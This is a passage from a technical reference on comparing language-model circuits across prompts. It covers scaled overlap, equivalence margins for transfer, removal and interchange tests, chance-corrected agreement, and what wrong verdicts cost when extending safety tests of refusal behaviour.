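Analysis settings can change the overlap even when the task stays the same. Méloux and colleagues extracted 330 circuits for the greater-than task from GPT-2 small while varying the settings. Together, these circuits used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, but seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Mahale found a median intersection over union of 0.04 between circuits for indirect object identification.

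Differences in circuit size may explain much of that low overlap. About a third of Mahale's circuits had 10 edges, and more than a quarter had 10,000. Even if a 10-edge circuit lay entirely within a 10,000-edge one, their IoU would be 0.001. Mahale acknowledges that circuit size distorts several of the study's combined results.

### Comparing overlap with its reference values

The calibrated criterion that follows is this reference's own proposal. It places the overlap between two kinds of prompt on a scale set by two reference values, then adds tests of what the circuits do. The scaled overlap is

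$$s = \frac{J - J_{\text{low}}}{J_{\text{high}} - J_{\text{low}}}$$

where $J$ is the IoU between circuits for the two kinds of prompt. $J_{\text{high}}$ is the average IoU between repeated extractions from the same kind of prompt. $J_{\text{low}}$ is the overlap expected without a shared mechanism, measured by chance or from unrelated tasks. All three values should come from the same model, extraction method and selection rule.

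For rare and common words in Pythia-1.4b, $J$ is 0.366 and $J_{\text{high}}$ is 0.385. The circuits contain 2.8% of the edges on average, so the chance level is 0.028/(2 − 0.028), or 0.014. This gives

$$s = \frac{0.366 - 0.014}{0.385 - 0.014} = 0.95$$

The overlap between frequency bands is therefore 95% of the way from chance to the overlap between repeated extractions. The confidence interval for the gap between $J$ and $J_{\text{high}}$ is 0.008 to 0.030, which corresponds to an $s$ of about 0.92 to 0.98 if the other values stay fixed. For the small models that Makou and colleagues trained on two different rules, $s$ is 0.11.

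The overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks would be a stricter lower value because it includes general-purpose components. If this overlap had an IoU of 0.30 in Pythia-1.4b, $s$ would fall to 0.78, and at 0.35 it would fall to 0.46. Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for both copying and subject–verb agreement from this model, so comparing the two sets would be a good start.

The scale becomes useless when the reference values are close together, as they were in Sheng and Fu's sparse model. It can also exceed 1 if circuits for different prompts overlap more than repeated extractions do. A high $s$ shows only that the circuits differ little more than repeated extractions do, so the criterion also requires evidence that they work in the same way.

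### Transfer within a fixed margin

Each circuit should work on the other prompts nearly as well as the circuit found on those prompts. The researcher has to decide in advance the largest acceptable loss, called the equivalence margin.

A loss that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that transfer succeeded. Suppose a transferred circuit loses 3 percentage points of accuracy, with a confidence interval from a gain of 3 to a loss of 9. The interval includes zero, so the loss is not significant, but the true loss could be as large as 9 points. With more prompts, the interval might narrow to a loss of between 2 and 4 points. The loss would then be significant but within a margin of 5 points.

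Equivalence testing starts by assuming that the loss is at least as large as the margin, and requires evidence against that assumption. For transfer, the researcher can calculate an upper 95% confidence limit for the loss in each direction. If both limits are below the margin, the circuits pass. Sun and Toneva's congruity test also starts by assuming that the interpretations differ.

Under Rai and colleagues' noise floor, a transfer counts as successful unless there is clear evidence that it failed, so noisier data make success easier to achieve. That is a reasonable way to look for clear failures, but it is weak support for claiming that two mechanisms are the same. An equivalence test requires evidence of sameness, so noisy data would leave the question open.

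The number of prompts limits how small the margin can be. Makou and colleagues tested circuits on 225 prompts per condition. If both circuits were about 90% accurate and their scores were independent, the upper limit on the loss would be nearly 5 points even if the observed loss were zero. Reducing that limit to 2 points would take about 1,200 prompts. Running both circuits on the same prompts can reduce the number needed, because their scores then tend to vary together.

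Repeated extractions can help set the margin. When Makou and colleagues tested circuits on new samples from the same frequency band, the ratio of new to original accuracy had a confidence interval of 0.990 to 1.007. An average loss of a few points between bands would therefore be larger than the loss from changing samples. Whether a loss of that size matters in practice depends on how the researcher plans to use the result.

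The margin also needs a stated baseline for the transferred score. Makou and colleagues removed the ten unrelated words from the middle of their copying prompts and extracted a new circuit from Pythia-160m. Its accuracy was 82.7% on the short prompts and 80.4% on the standard ones. The circuit from the standard prompts had an accuracy of 88.9% on the short prompts and 92.4% on the standard ones. Each circuit did nearly as well on the other's prompts as on its own, and Makou and colleagues report a transfer efficiency of 96.7%.

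However, the short-prompt circuit scored 12 points lower than the standard circuit on standard prompts. It may simply be a poorer circuit, since it also did worse than the standard circuit on its own prompts. The researcher could reduce this problem by first matching the circuits in size and in accuracy on their own prompts.

### Removal, interchange and a positive control

Transfer shows that a circuit can produce the behaviour, but not that the full model depends on it. The next test is to remove the edges that the two circuits share and leave the rest of the model intact. This should harm performance on both prompts more than removing the same number of random edges, and should harm performance on an unrelated task less.

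Parts can pass this removal test without carrying the information that determines the answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons that mattered when Qwen3-0.6B answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27% on the original questions and by 24% on ten new ones, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect.

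The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question. The model's answers depended on their output, but Yavuz found no evidence that they represented anything about the city in question. A comparison based on which parts the circuits shared and what happened when those parts were removed would have classed the neurons as a shared mechanism for recalling capitals.

An interchange test, like the one Makou and colleagues ran on the residual stream, can check whether the shared parts carry the same kind of information on both prompts. If they do, copying their activations from one prompt into the other should change the model's answer to the one the copied information implies. The activations should come from a point before the model has computed its answer.

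Losing the original answer isn't enough to show that two prompts use the same mechanism. In a second experiment, Yavuz gave three small models two-step questions. One went from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. Copying 12 neurons' activations from a question with the answer "Simba" often made the models answer "Simba" instead. But activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the models' preference for the correct answer, so part of the effect was general disruption.

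Yavuz also tested every subset of these 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group reversed the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone. Requiring exactly the same neurons on two prompts would be too strict, since different neurons can have the same effect even on one prompt.

Interchange needs a success threshold, and results close to the threshold require many more trials. He and colleagues prove that a test with error rate $\alpha$ that is certain to confirm a true claim eventually needs an average of at least

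$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. $D^*$ is the average information each trial provides against the closest alternative for which the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that swapping one set of components works more than 90% of the time, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. If the true success rate is 95%, the minimum is about 180 trials. If it is 92%, the minimum is about 1,260. In He and colleagues' experiments on circuits, the actual number was 3.5 to 19 times the theoretical minimum.

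The same tests should also detect a difference in a positive control, such as Makou and colleagues' models with two rules. That difference should be no larger than the one the researcher suspects.

Finally, the researcher can repeat the comparison with other defensible settings and report how often the conclusion holds, in line with Mahale's rule. A conclusion that two circuits are the same mechanism is less convincing if it is reversed under a different ablation method.

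### Four combinations of overlap and transfer

The table assumes that each circuit works well on its own prompts. "High" means close to the overlap between repeated extractions, and "good" means within the margin in both directions.

| Scaled overlap | Transfer | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| high | good | a shared mechanism at the circuits' level of detail, if removal and interchange agree |
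| high | poor | mostly shared parts, with an important part missing or used differently |
| low | good | two circuits that can each produce the behaviour on both prompts |
| low | poor | different mechanisms, if the positive control worked |

High overlap with good transfer is the best evidence that two circuits use the same mechanism, but it doesn't rule out differences within components. If the circuits came from mixed datasets, each circuit could also contain two mechanisms.

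Two circuits that overlap heavily but transfer poorly may still implement the same algorithm. A circuit can fail even on its own task when a few parts are missing, as Hanna and colleagues found with IOI. Adding the target circuit's missing edges in small groups could show whether a few connections explain the poor transfer.

If two circuits overlap little but each works on the other's prompt, this could mean that the model has interchangeable paths, or that the extraction method found two ways to reproduce the behaviour, one of which the full model doesn't normally use. Removing each circuit from the full model on each prompt helps distinguish these cases, though backup components can hide the effect of the removal.

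Average accuracy can make two circuits look more alike than they are, because they may fail on different prompts. Mahale found that pairs of IOI circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable.

The smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so their disagreement is weak evidence about working circuits. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the most accurate circuits, which were right on about 95% of prompts. These circuits gave the same result on most prompts but made different errors.

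Makou and colleagues report that circuits in their four larger models agreed on 78–93% of prompts. High accuracy alone could produce this much agreement. Two circuits that are each right on 88% of prompts would agree on 79% even if their errors were unrelated, and with accuracies of 96%, they would agree on 92%. Reports of agreement should therefore include kappa or a similar correction for chance.

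Low overlap and poor transfer together are the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. They are much weaker evidence if repeated extractions also overlap little or fail on each other's prompts, since the method may then be too unreliable to detect a shared mechanism.

Some pairs of circuits transfer well in only one direction. In Pythia-1.4b, the circuits for rare and common words have an $s$ of 0.95, but they would fail a strict test of two-way transfer because the common-word circuits did much worse on rarer words. This result supports a large shared core, but a researcher would have to repeat the test with circuits of equal size before concluding that rare words require something extra.

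### The cost of a wrong verdict

A developer who has tested whether a model refuses dangerous requests may want to apply the result to untested rewordings. If the developer wrongly concludes that the model uses the same mechanism on them, a failure could go undiscovered. This is usually worse than wrongly concluding that the mechanism is different, which would lead to unnecessary tests.

Let $p$ be the probability that a verdict of "same" is wrong, and $h$ the probability that a wrong verdict hides a failure. If a missed failure costs $C_f$ and testing the new prompts costs $C_t$, skipping the test is worthwhile only when

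$$p\,h\,C_f < C_t$$

If a missed failure costs 1,000 times as much as the test and $h$ is 0.1, $p$ must be below 1%. The developer should then choose a small equivalence margin and a low error rate. If the new prompts are cheap to run, testing them directly is better than relying on a circuit comparison.

Wrongly concluding that two mechanisms are different can also cause harm. An engineer might disable a circuit believing that the model uses it only for dangerous requests, then find that the model also used it for ordinary ones. Before disabling the circuit, the engineer needs evidence that the mechanisms differ, not just a failure to show that they are the same.

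A model can use the same mechanism on two prompts and still behave differently. If it refuses requests by detecting the names of dangerous substances, it may process an obscure name through the same circuit but fail to detect it, and so comply with the request. The developer still has to know which inputs the mechanism works on.

### Extending the verdict to many prompts

Small differences between circuits can add up across a series of prompts. Suppose each circuit has ten edges, and each step replaces one of the original edges. Neighbouring circuits share nine edges and have an IoU of 0.82, but after ten steps none of the original edges remain. The effect is milder in Rai and colleagues' box questions, where overlap is higher between neighbouring positions than between the first and the eighth.

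Circuit transfer between prompts is not necessarily transitive. The circuit found on prompt 1 may work on prompt 2, and the circuit found on prompt 2 may work on prompt 3, while the circuit found on prompt 1 fails on prompt 3. Linking every pair of prompts that passes a transfer test can therefore produce groups containing pairs that fail it.

Testing every pair avoids this, but 100 prompts make 4,950 pairs, each with two directions of transfer. Comparing every prompt with one well-studied reference prompt takes only 99 comparisons. It also limits how much any two circuits can differ, because the Jaccard distance (1 − IoU) between them can't exceed the sum of their distances from the reference circuit. So if every circuit has an IoU of at least 0.8 with the reference, any two of them have an IoU of at least 0.6.

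A circuit that transfers from one prompt to a second, and from the second to a third, may not transfer from the first to the third. A developer who wants to extend a safety test should therefore compare each new prompt directly with the prompts that were tested. Matching an untested prompt is not enough, even if that prompt passed the comparison.
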